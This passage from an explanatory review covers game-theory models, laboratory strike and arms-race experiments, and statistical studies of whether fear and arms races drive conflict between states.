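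Frightened states could also talk to each other. In the arms game of *Arms Races and Negotiations*, leaders at first cannot communicate, and a few greedy ones can drive everyone else to build weapons. Baliga and Sjöström then let each leader send a message, "Hawk" or "Dove", before deciding whether to build. The messages are cheap talk. Every leader, however tough, wants the other side to hold back, so none has an obvious reason to tell the truth. If all the tougher leaders said "Hawk" and all the milder ones said "Dove", an arms race would be certain.

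Their solution is stranger. It divides leaders into three groups by their cost of building, which is lowest for the very tough.

| Leader | Says | If the other says "Dove" | If the other says "Hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | "Dove" | builds | builds |
| Fairly tough | "Hawk" | builds | holds back |
| Normal | "Dove" | holds back | builds |

Very tough leaders pretend to be doves because they want to arm against an unarmed rival. Normal leaders say "Dove" truthfully. Only fairly tough leaders admit to being hawks. They mainly want to match the other side, and saying "Hawk" lets them predict what it will do, because another self-declared hawk will hold back and anyone else will build. Their admission also stops fear from spreading among those who say "Dove". That group now contains a few very tough leaders and many normal ones, with no fairly tough leaders through whom fear could spread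 from the first to the second.

The earlier example shows how large this effect can be. Costs are again spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an unarmed leader who faces an armed one loses 12. Without talk, both sides build in every row of this table.

| Greedy leaders | Very tough | Fairly tough | Neither builds | One builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 15% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
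| 0.1% | 6% | 1.5% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.001% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 98% | 1% | 0.3% |

Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem is that the chance of restraint approaches certainty as greedy leaders become rarer. The table suggests they must be very rare. With one greedy leader in a thousand, 6% of leaders still lie about being doves, and normal leaders are still deceived. Baliga and Sjöström show that any talk that prevents an otherwise certain arms race must have this drawback, since a greedy leader who admitted to being greedy would only warn the other side.

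In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a leader who lies gains by seeming calm, not alarmed. When 5% of leaders are greedy, a leader who says "Hawk" meets an armed rival 85% of the time, compared with 36% for one who says "Dove". Their example is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, and didn't intend to keep it.

The theorem shows only that useful talk is possible. Leaders may ignore each other's messages, and in another equilibrium talk prevents an arms race only about half of the time. Talk also can't help when striking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then more like a prisoner's dilemma.

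### The extremist's message

In the 2004 game, the leaders send messages themselves. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, an extremist sends them, and everybody knows what the extremist wants. It is therefore surprising that anyone listens, which Baliga and Sjöström explain by assuming that the extremist has inside knowledge of one country's leader.

In this illustrative example, the extremist knows the leader of country A, which faces country B. Each leader's cost of arming is again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. A state that arms alone gains 2, and an unarmed state facing an armed one loses 6. Without the extremist, leaders arm if their cost is below 3.3, so neither side arms 44% of the time.

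A hawkish extremist wants A to arm and B not to. If the cost of arming for A's leader is below 3.4, the leader will arm anyway, and a provocation would only make B more likely to arm. If the cost is above 4.4, the leader won't arm even after a provocation. The extremist therefore provokes B only when the cost is in between, which happens 10% of the time. B's leader can infer this, so after a provocation B expects A to arm. B then arms with 60% probability instead of 33%, and A's leader, expecting this, arms too.

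When there is no provocation, B can also infer that A's leader isn't one of those between 3.4 and 4.4, none of whom would have armed if left alone. Baliga and Sjöström compare this inference to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. Because of it, B arms 35% of the time even without a provocation. Overall, the chance that neither side arms falls from 44% to 36%. Even A's most hawkish leaders lose out, because B is more likely to be armed whether or not there is a provocation.

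Leaders can try to ignore a provocation, and a calm outcome is possible after one because B has just learned that A's leader would rather not arm. But each leader gains if the other calms down, so an appeal for calm doesn't prove anything about the intentions of the person making it. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), Baliga says, "The tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation."

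Baliga and Sjöström apply their argument to Pakistan's military intelligence agency, the ISI. Militants it sponsored attacked the Indian parliament in 2001 and Mumbai in 2008, when Pakistan's leaders had priorities other than fighting India. In their account, the attacks were some evidence that those leaders did not already want war, because if they had, there would have been no need to provoke one.

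The extremist in this model likes aggression for its own sake, but a frightened adviser could do the same damage. Suppose an adviser has the same cost of arming as a leader with a cost of 4, but expects to lose 10 instead of 6 from facing an armed rival unarmed. If the leader holds back, the adviser expects to lose about 3.5, a 35% chance of losing 10. If a provocation makes the leader arm, the adviser expects to lose 3.2. So the adviser provokes in exactly the cases in which the extremist would. Baliga and Sjöström's model has no such adviser. Their extremist differs from the leader only in the cost of arming, and a hawkish extremist gains from arming. But if the adviser takes the extremist's place, the two leaders reason as before, so alarm could have the same effect as a taste for aggression. The adviser would then get the policy it wanted, and both countries would be worse off.

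All of this requires strategic complements. Under strategic substitutes, a message that makes B more aggressive makes A back down, which a hawkish extremist doesn't want, so only a pacifist has any influence. The pacifist stages something like a peace rally when A's leader would otherwise arm but would give way to a determined rival. The rally makes B more aggressive, and A backs down. B gains, A loses, and the chance of peace could rise or fall.

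### Talks that encourage arming

Making disputes safer may also make preparing for them more attractive. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) study two states that secretly decide whether to arm and then bargain over a prize. Fighting destroys part of the prize. Neither state knows the other's strength, and wars happen because strong states risk fighting rivals that might be weak.

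Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the prize, a strong state beats a weak one nine times in ten, and arming costs 16% of the prize. These illustrative numbers meet the conditions of their theorems. Without talks, each state arms with 60% probability. A weak state gives way to a strong one, and war breaks out only if both are strong, which happens 36% of the time.

Now suppose the two sides meet before bargaining and tell each other how strong they are, and that this prevents one in ten wars between strong states. If states armed as before, the chance of war would fall from 36% to 32.4%. But being strong is now less risky, so more states arm until the extra risk of facing another strong state cancels the benefit.

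| | Chance that a state arms | Chance of war | Average payoff to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 36% | 0.368 |
| Direct talks | 67% | 40% | 0.353 |
| Confidential mediator | 55% | 27% | 0.385 |

The mediator does better because it hears each side separately, though it has no information, money or troops of its own. It sometimes proposes an even split between a strong state and a weak one without telling the strong state that its opponent is weak. The strong state accepts because its opponent might also be strong. A weak state therefore does better than it would by admitting its weakness directly, and has less reason to arm or to pretend to have armed.

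The mediator must also be willing to walk out. In the example, it abandons the talks in 92% of cases in which both sides say they are strong, and war follows. Without that threat, weak states would claim to be strong. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no other institution without information or resources of its own could do better, even one also meant to discourage arming. They cite evidence that real mediators value being able to quit, though few would find it easy to quit that often.

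The theorems cover a middle range of arming costs, which in this example runs only from about 0.151 to 0.168 of the prize. The claim that talks raise the total risk of war may depend on such exact numbers, but the general point that a safer dispute can attract more weapons doesn't.

Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2022), in *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, extend the argument to outsiders who intervene to protect victims. They find that interventions that make war less destructive across the board make conflict more likely. The 2019 payoffs help show why. Without talks, if war destroyed 19.5% of the prize instead of 20%, the chance of arming would rise from 60% to 66%, and the chance of war from 36% to 44%. In the 2022 model, making arms more expensive also makes destructive wars more likely. In the 2019 model without talks, it leads to less war, so its effect seems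 to depend on how the states bargain. Some other forms of intervention do help keep the peace.

None of these models rewards fear as such. Meirowitz and colleagues' states want to look strong, the tough leaders in the cheap-talk game want to look harmless, and the extremist gains by provoking a rival. Treisman's challengers get better terms if they would lose little by fighting. In models like these, fear benefits a state only if it makes the state readier to fight or arm, and others can see this. That is a narrower version of the second link than the claim about alarm needs, although it may cover many of the cases that worry governments most. A state that others believe would strike out of panic can extract concessions much as a strong one can, but a merely anxious state can't unless it has allies who have agreed to defer to its judgement.

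The models also cover only one dispute, or at most two. They show why a state might exaggerate its strength or hide its aims, but no actor in them learns over the years that alarm is rewarded. To show such learning, one would need to see actors change their behaviour after watching others get rewarded.

### Why checking is hard

Inspections seem like the natural way to separate frightened states from greedy ones, since a state that says it is arming only out of fear could agree to stop and let its rival check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) starts from the puzzle that such agreements are uncommon even though almost every state would save money by making them.

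The usual explanation for the lack of arms agreements is that states fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the full reason, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors in. They show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because both sides would be as well placed to fight as without one and would save the cost of arming.

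Inspectors checking for violations also see other things, such as where a state's defences are weak. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side is tempted to use what it has learned. Suppose inspectors must be able to catch 70% of violations to deter them. If a state can safely allow inspections that catch up to 80%, an agreement can set the level anywhere between 70% and 80%. If it can safely allow only 50%, no agreement is possible, even if both states want one.

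This trade-off is worse for some weapons and states than for others. Plants that make fissile material are large and few, so inspectors can watch them without going everywhere. Turning the material into a bomb takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing, so checking for it could mean searching many military bases. A country with a free press and civilian-owned factories has fewer secrets to lose than one in which the army runs everything.

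Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but made no agreement on land or air forces. Britain resisted inspections of those forces because they would have shown how little it had. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France look worthless. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators avoided the same problem with medium-range missiles. They dropped the idea of inspecting any site at any time, and the Americans devised a sensor for one missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

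Baliga and Sjöström's model of ambiguity offers one reason why Saddam Hussein might have refused to show that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman give another reason, his fear of being overthrown. The United States supported attempts to overthrow him during the 1990s. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt.

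Saddam stood to lose more from inspections than he would gain from the concession, so he failed the test at the start of this section, just as a ruler with weapons to hide would have. A government in greater danger has more to lose from openness, so the governments with the most reason to be afraid may be the least able to prove that fear is their only motive.

A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the problem by reporting only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. In Iraq, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

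## Laboratory experiments on fear and arming

The players in these models arm or attack only when the odds justify it. Real people may be more or less easily frightened than that. Experimenters can test this by giving people money to lose and a way to attack each other. If attackers win nothing, greed can't explain the attacks.

### Attacks with nothing to gain

The simplest design is the preemptive strike game, which Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi published in 2013. Two strangers each receive some money and see a red button on a screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both keep everything. Otherwise, the first to press loses a small sum, and the other loses a large one and can't hit back. Pressing never earns a player money, yet nearly half of the players in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) attacked when both had a button.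 When only one player had a button, one in 26 used it.

The experimenters then asked the 16 attackers who had faced an armed opponent to imagine a second button that would disarm the opponent at the same small cost to both players. Horita (2021) reports in *Conjecturing Harmful Intent and Preemptive Strike in Paranoia* that 13 of them preferred it. Most had wanted protection and had no wish to do harm.

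A replication in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* (2022) gave a less clear result. Of 69 players who faced an armed opponent, 57% attacked, but so did 32% of the 71 whose opponent could do nothing. Fear therefore accounted for about 24 percentage points of the attack rate, and spite or some other motive for the rest. When the experimenters also offered a protective button, only 13% of the first group and 17% of the second attacked.

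Whether it pays to attack out of fear depends on how many other people do. Let *k* be the cost of pressing, *L* the victim's loss and *p* the chance that the other player presses. If both press and each is equally likely to be first, pressing is the better choice when

*p* > 2*k* / (*k* + *L*).

Mifune and colleagues gave students 500 yen each. Attacking cost 100 yen and being attacked cost 400, so attacking paid off on average only if the chance of the other player attacking was above 40%. In one-to-one games, about 42% attacked. At that rate, players averaged about 335 yen whether or not they attacked, so fear neither helped nor hurt them. Horita ran the game online with 290 Americans, who had 50 cents each. Attacking cost 10 cents and being attacked cost 50, which put the cutoff at one third, but only 19% attacked. The attackers were too afraid, and they ended up with about 4 cents less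 on average than if they had held back.

### Rival nationalities

In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play three times, once against a student from each country. The only thing they knew about an opponent was the national flag they were shown. An American who attacked first kept $12 of $14, and the victim got nothing. The sums in the other two countries were similar.

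Chinese students attacked Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they attacked other Chinese, and they attacked Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students attacked Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they attacked other Japanese, and they attacked Americans 11 points more often. American students attacked all three nationalities at similar rates. In every country, students who expected more attacks from foreigners were more likely to attack them. The average expected chance of being attacked ranged from 34%, among Chinese students facing other Chinese, to 62%, among Japanese students facing Chinese. With these payoffs, attacking made financial sense once that chance exceeded a cutoff between 18% and 25%, so the average student had a financial reason to attack in every pairing. Many still held back, and attack rates were often lower than students expected.

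Group labels alone don't seem to produce this effect. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, divided players into arbitrary groups and found that players attacked insiders and outsiders equally often. What people have heard about a rival may matter more. In a second study, Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two short CNN interviews about economic relations with China before they played. Those who saw the gloomier interview attacked Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. Among those who saw the more hopeful one, the gap was 3 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the gaps was only marginally significant, and the interviews also differed in how likeable viewers found the speaker. Anger about China's rise explained more of the effect than distrust did.

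This is some evidence for the third link of the claim, that others become more alarmed too. Two or three minutes of television seem to have made people more willing to attack strangers who had done nothing. However, the alarm came from a broadcaster, and nobody was rewarded for it.

### Groups and their most nervous members

The first link is that the most alarmed actor determines the response. No strike game tests this directly, but Mifune and colleagues came close by pitting individuals and groups of three against each other. The 399 students formed 200 parties, 50 in each position. Groups had five minutes to discuss whether to attack, and each member had the same money at stake as a lone player. The attack rates below are calculated from the paper's test statistics.

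| Who decides | Opponent | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 42% |
| One person | Group of three | 34% |
| Group of three | One person | 72% |
| Group of three | Group of three | 44% |

If group members were as ready to attack as lone players facing the same opponent, letting one willing member commit the group (the highest-alarm rule) would have led about 80% of groups to attack an individual and 71% to attack another group. Majority voting would have led to 38% and 27%. Groups facing one person behaved almost as if the highest-alarm rule applied, while groups facing another group fell between the two rules. This is only suggestive, because discussion may have changed members' minds and the experimenters didn't record what each member wanted beforehand.

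Mifune and colleagues expected people to attack groups most often, but found the opposite. They suggest that groups may have overestimated how frightened a lone opponent would be. Lone players were in fact the least likely to attack. Their 34% attack rate was below the 40% cutoff above which attacking them would have paid off, so groups would have done slightly better to hold back. Lone players, the calmer side, lost more by holding back. Given how often groups attacked, a lone player could expect about 212 yen from holding back and about 292 yen from attacking.

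### Suspicious people

People also differ in how readily they suspect others. Players in Horita's online game had filled in a questionnaire on paranoid thoughts about a week earlier. Those with higher scores were more likely to think their partner planned to reduce their money, and players who thought so were more likely to attack. But the direct connection between paranoia and attacking was weak enough to be due to chance.

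Horita (2023), in *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, tested the same question with 884 participants in a game where the suspicious player could do no harm. One player chose between giving both players 50 cents and leaving the other with only 10. Some of these players also lost 10 cents of their own money if they chose the meaner option. The other player, without seeing the choice, could accept it or take a guaranteed 30 cents.

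When the mean option cost money, 1.7% of people chose it, and 3.4% did when it was free. The people on the receiving end guessed 36% and 40%, respectively. Those with more paranoid thoughts guessed higher, but they were no more likely to take the safe 30 cents. Taking the risk instead was the better bet for anyone who put the chance of the mean option below half, so even a suspicious player could sensibly take it.

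In these experiments, suspicious people often didn't act on their suspicions, at least when only a few cents were at stake. The highest-alarm rule turns one party's suspicion directly into action, so an ally that defers to that party's fears may respond more strongly than the party would have alone.

### An arms race in thirteen rounds

The strike games give players a weapon at the start, so testing whether fear makes people build weapons requires a game in which players can buy them. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) ran a game in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other, wiping out the victim's earnings and most of its future income. They found no pure nastiness among players, but a strong fear of it. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80% of players to strike in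 that game, and they added an arms race to it.

The 228 participants, students at an Australian university, played in fixed pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player won between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 in a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the player with more rockets struck, the other lost everything earned so far and 90% of future winnings. If the two had equal numbers, a strike by either imposed these losses on both. A player with fewer rockets who struck was the only one to suffer them. Neither rockets nor strikes earned money, so players who cared only about money and expected the same of others would never have bought a rocket.

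| Treatment | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One side starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Same, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

Of the players who bought rockets in the first two treatments, 82% said they wanted insurance against attack, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. In 12 of the 29 pairs with visible rockets, both players bought one every round, each spending AU$12 on weapons that neither used.

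In the other 17 pairs, one player fell behind at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. This result is the closest these experiments come to showing the second link, in which alarm brings an advantage, because a player who skipped a purchase usually lost nearly everything. But the advantage came from having rockets, so a terrified player who hadn't bought any was as exposed as a trusting one.

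The results for the third link are mixed. Players who couldn't see their opponent's rockets spent about as much as those who could, so a large part of the arming can't have been a reaction to the other side's arming. Among pairs that avoided a strike, those with visible rockets spent more (AU$10.38 each against AU$7.96), which suggests some reaction, although these pairs may have been unusual to begin with. Arming could also provoke an attack. When one side started half a rocket ahead, eight of the stronger players struck after a delay, and in five of those cases the weaker player had bought at least one rocket before the strike.

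Nine other players with a head start struck in the first round. They could have stayed safe more cheaply by buying one rocket for AU$1, which would have kept them ahead whatever the other player did, and striking later only if the other armed. Peace was more common when the lead was bigger. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs in this treatment kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the gap was only half a rocket.

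Secrecy prevented most strikes because nobody could be sure of being ahead. All three strikes with hidden rockets ruined both players, and one was a mistake. Trade also made strikes much rarer, but spending on rockets didn't fall. It let the two players split AU$7 each round if they could agree, which they almost always did, usually equally. Players demanded only about 3 cents more per round for each rocket they owned, and even that effect was statistically doubtful.

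The fourth link predicts that security competition gets worse as rounds repeat. But when rockets were visible, 6 of the 13 strikes came in round two, the first round in which either player could have an advantage. The danger was greatest at the start, and pairs that got through it stayed at peace, though at high expense.

### Reassurance and talk

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's claim that frightened security seekers can always find a concession that reassures. They had 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, play the two-round game described earlier between 24 and 43 times each with random partners, for 8,046 observations. A computer made each player a security seeker or a greedy type and told both players the chance that the other was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which a security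 seeker could earn up to $1. Between the rounds, players guessed each other's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

Concessions worked as Kydd described. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of cooperative moves when the first round was worth little and nearly 85% when it was worth most, but frightened players rarely cooperated at the highest stakes. Pairs of security seekers therefore did best at moderate stakes.

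These pairs still cooperated much less than the theory predicts. With all levels of trust combined, their cooperation in the second round peaked at a little over 40%. With two-thirds trust it peaked at 54%, although the model predicts cooperation every time. With one-third trust, pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes. So initial fear mattered a good deal, contrary to Kydd's claim.

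Some of this was excessive pessimism, since security seekers refused to cooperate in the first round 43% of the time even when cooperating was the better choice. In one condition with high trust, refusing earned them an average of 65 cents and cooperating earned 91. The refusers also learned less from a partner's friendly move. Afterwards they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for cooperators. In this game, alarm cost the alarmed player money and also hurt others, because each refusal lowered the expected payoff of cooperating for everyone who might meet a refuser.

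Behaviour didn't change noticeably between early and late plays, but this is weak evidence against the fourth link because players kept changing partners and couldn't build up a grievance. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a declining power that must accept a rising power's offer or fight before it gets weaker. Repeated interaction and communication each made these wars less likely.

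*Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (Khan, 2017) adapts Baliga and Sjöström's arms game. In this version, theory predicts that an arms race is certain if players can't exchange messages. Here too, fewer players made aggressive choices when they could exchange messages first.

Experiments on messages from outsiders match the worry about alarm more closely, but two of them reached different results. Both start from Baliga and Sjöström's prediction that a hawkish extremist with inside knowledge can frighten two leaders into conflict. In Khan's version, hawkish recommendations sometimes raised the number of aggressive choices, but never by a statistically significant amount. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) found that a hawkish message made hawkish play more likely and a dovish message made it less likely.

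The messages did not influence players in the way the theory predicted. They revealed nothing about what the senders privately knew, and players responded in much the same way whether the sender stood to gain from conflict or from peace. Evdokimov and Garfagnini think the messages served as focal points, Schelling's term for something that draws everyone's expectations to the same outcome. If each player thinks the other may act on a warning, both have a reason to act on it, even if neither believes it. Public alarm could then spread without persuading anybody, though Khan's result is a reason to be cautious.

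### From students to states

Even when both sides could attack, attack rates in the strike game ranged from 19% in Horita's online game to 72% among groups of three facing one person, so we can't infer much about governments from any single rate. The comparisons between treatments are more reliable. In both experiments that removed the opponent's ability to attack, players attacked much less often, which is good evidence that fear alone can cause some people to attack.

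It is hard to say whether experiments with small stakes overstate or understate the danger of fear. By the formula above, a state that could be destroyed should attack on less suspicion than a student who could lose $14. But a real attack kills people, and governments usually have more than 30 seconds to decide. They also have advisers, who might calm them down or, as the groups in Mifune and colleagues' work suggest, alarm them further.

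Students may also differ from officials. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers are more rational than students, concessions should still be able to reassure them, but they might not share the students' excessive pessimism. Yoder and Haynes also mention research in which military officers and students made different choices. Jing and colleagues expect leaders to share the fears of the societies they grew up in, but note that party politics and reputation could push them in other directions.

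A more basic limit is that the strike games and the rocket game contain no greedy players by design, so any fear in them is groundless until somebody acts on it. These experiments can show that groundless fear is enough to start a fight, but not how often a frightened government is wrong about its rival.

None of these experiments directly rewards the more alarmed player. To test this, researchers could ask the members of each group every round how likely an attack is. In some groups, the highest answer would decide the group's response, and the player who gave it would be paid. In comparison groups, the average answer would decide the response, and nobody would be paid for their answer. A separate private guess, with a prize for accuracy as in Yoder and Haynes's design, would show whether players had learned to feel more fear or only to claim it.

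## Statistical studies of rival states and groups

Researchers have looked for the loop outside the laboratory using about two centuries of government records on arms spending and wars. Most of this research is about whether arms races lead to war. Richardson noted that historians mention an arms race for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some.

### Arms races and war

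In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) fitted curves to the major powers' military spending to estimate how fast each side was arming before 99 serious disputes. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only three of the other 71.

Diehl (1983), in a reply also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce these figures. Wallace had not published his arms race scores, and his formula could count a rapid buildup by one side as an arms race. He had also counted each pair of opponents in the world wars separately, even when a pair, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, began fighting in a war already under way. Diehl's count of major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970 showed only a small difference in how often disputes with and without arms races led to war.

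Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and dropping the contested pairs from the world wars hardly changed it. Sample's figures in this table use Diehl's measure of an arms race.

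| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Share that became wars | Other disputes | Share that became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 82% | 71 | 4% |
| Diehl | 13 | 23% | 73 | 12% |
| Sample | 53 | 26% | 204 | 8% |

If arms races had no connection with war, a gap as large as Diehl's would still occur by chance about three times in ten, and one as large as Sample's about three times in 10,000. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, pairs of states that regard each other as enemies, show a similar pattern to Sample's. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a build-up on both sides, 21% led to at least 1,000 deaths, compared with 8% of the rest, although that measure of build-ups is still provisional. The association between arms races and war seems real, but about three-quarters of Sample's disputes after arms races ended without war, and more than half of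 the wars occurred without an arms race.

These counts include only disputes that started, so they leave out any that arms prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 don't. Ten of the racing pairs get into a dispute, and three of those go to war. Fifty of the other pairs get into a dispute, and five go to war. War then follows 30% of the disputes between racing pairs and 10% of the others, even though the racing pairs fight fewer wars.

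*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) identified arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether a dispute followed. Racing rivals had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, when they should have had fewer disputes if races deterred them. A second model, which treated starting a dispute and escalating it to war as separate steps, also showed no deterrence. This is the best evidence that an arms race is at least a sign of a higher risk of conflict.

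### Arming because war is coming

Arms races may warn of war without causing it. States arm when they expect war, and the same quarrel can produce both the weapons and the fighting. Suppose that one dispute in five concerns something so important that it has a 40% chance of ending in war, that the others have a 5% chance, and that arms make no difference to these chances. If states race before three-quarters of the important disputes and 15% of the minor ones, war will follow 24% of the disputes that come after a race and 7% of the rest, which is almost the same gap as Sample's.

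*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats a race as a way for uncertain rivals to learn about each other, and its tests suggest that races are most likely when the two sides are competing over something important to them. Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, doubted that Sample had settled the question and wanted tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Sample later found that build-ups made escalation more likely among both rivals and non-rivals. Rider, Findley and Diehl, who studied the years 1816 to 2000, gave more weight to the history of each rivalry.

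A more important gap for the idea of a loop is that later researchers have mostly measured how fast spending rises, not whether the rise is speeding up. Richardson thought the dangerous races were those in which the yearly increases kept growing. An alliance that went from 2 units of arms to 10 in shrinking steps, like the one in the earlier example, could count as having been in an arms race, and so could one whose arms grew without limit. A link between races and wars therefore doesn't show that the races were self-reinforcing.

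*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and counted any armed conflict that involved a government and caused at least 25 battle deaths in a year. It compared each country with itself over time, adjusting for worldwide trends and recent fighting. Higher military spending had no significant association with conflict in the same year or over the next two or three. A 12% rise in spending, which is a typical yearly change, was associated with a 2% lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, or about half a percentage point, since countries were in conflict 26% of the time. The reduction was about the same after twenty years.

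Benmelech and Monteiro argue that this result understates how much spending deters, because states that arm in expectation of war make spending look more dangerous than it is. Economic growth could bias the result the other way, since a country that grows richer can buy more weapons and may also have fewer rebellions. The result also varied by type of government. The same 12% rise went with a 3.6% fall in conflict for democracies and a 0.84% increase for autocracies. Nearly all of the fall came from conflicts inside countries, where the opponent is a rebel group rather than a rival government.

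A pair of states' combined spending had no significant effect on direct conflict between them. When the count of conflicts also included cases in which one state backed the other's enemies, an 11% rise in combined spending was associated with a 5.3% fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. That estimate rests on only 61 conflicts.

This result and the one on strategic rivals can both be right, because most military spending isn't part of an arms race, and the earlier researchers picked out the unusual cases in which two enemies built up together. Still, conflict became slightly less common over the following decades, when it should have become more common if every increase in arms fed a spiral. The wars that did happen were deadlier, and the same 12% rise went with 1.8% more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its own people.

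### Do rivals react to each other's spending?

The third link in the claim is that others respond to alarm with more alarm or more arms. Researchers can test for the arms response by estimating Richardson's equations from military budgets. A looser test is whether one side's past spending helps predict the other's spending, after accounting for the other's own past spending. If it doesn't, the two series are statistically independent, however hostile the governments may be.

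*Arms Race Modeling* applies this test to twelve pairs of spending series commonly described as arms races. In most pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. Greece and Turkey, which are both in NATO and have been rivals for generations, are often studied. *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) found that the two countries' spending was linked over the long run, but not in the way that Richardson's equations require. *From Arming to Fighting?*, which also covers Greece and the Ottoman Empire, reports no significant association between mutual build-ups and the start of armed disputes. Disputes became more likely only when rivalry, territorial claims and alliances were all present.

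Smith cites evidence that military spending by India and Pakistan followed a stable action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. *Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2008) lists the pair among the few cases with consistent support for Richardson's model, though other researchers disagree.

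A failed test may be weak evidence about the rivals, because estimates change with the exchange rate used to compare budgets, the number of years of delay assumed and the other factors a researcher controls for. Richardson defined his terms so loosely that a persistent researcher could keep adjusting them until the equations fit. The spending figures are also poor. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues warn in *Measuring Arms* (2025) that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings, and they have combined many sources into a new data set to reduce the problem.

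Researchers who study many countries at once find much clearer signs of reaction. In *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures*, Yesilyurt and Elhorst used data on 144 countries from 1993 to 2007 and tried 32 combinations of statistical model and definition of "neighbour". They found that a country's military burden, the share of national income it spent on its military, depended mainly on what other countries spent. The best definition of a neighbour combined shared land or sea borders with the influence of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which react to one another and affect everyone else. Past spending also had a strong effect, and earlier researchers had found that most of one year's military burden carries over into the next.

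In *Military expenditure*, Collier and Hoeffler estimated an "arms race multiplier" from worldwide data for 1960 to 1999. They found that an initial rise in one country's spending eventually leads to a rise more than twice as large in both that country and its neighbour. Richardson's equations give a sense of how strong a reaction this implies. If the two sides are identical, an initial rise of 1 on one side leads to a final rise of at least 2 on the other only if each side's reaction is at least about 78% of its restraint. Such a race is expensive, but it settles as long as that figure stays below 100%. The multiplier can't be used to detect a runaway race, however, because it describes only races that settle.

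Collier and Hoeffler found no sign that military spending deters rebellion, which contradicts Benmelech and Monteiro. If Collier and Hoeffler are right, a government that arms because it fears its own rebels could provoke its neighbours without becoming safer at home.

These findings don't separate fear from other reasons to match a neighbour's military spending. Neighbours may be responding to a common enemy, or may be allies who have agreed to spend more. Budget data can show that countries' spending moves together, but not that the most frightened country leads the others.

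### Attacks and reprisals

Violence is easier to observe day by day than fear. In *The Cycle of Violence?* (2008), Jaeger and Paserman tested whether deaths on one side of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict helped predict later killings by the other, after the second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September 2000. They found that Israeli killings of Palestinians rose predictably after Palestinians killed Israelis, but Palestinian killings of Israelis showed no predictable response to Israeli violence.

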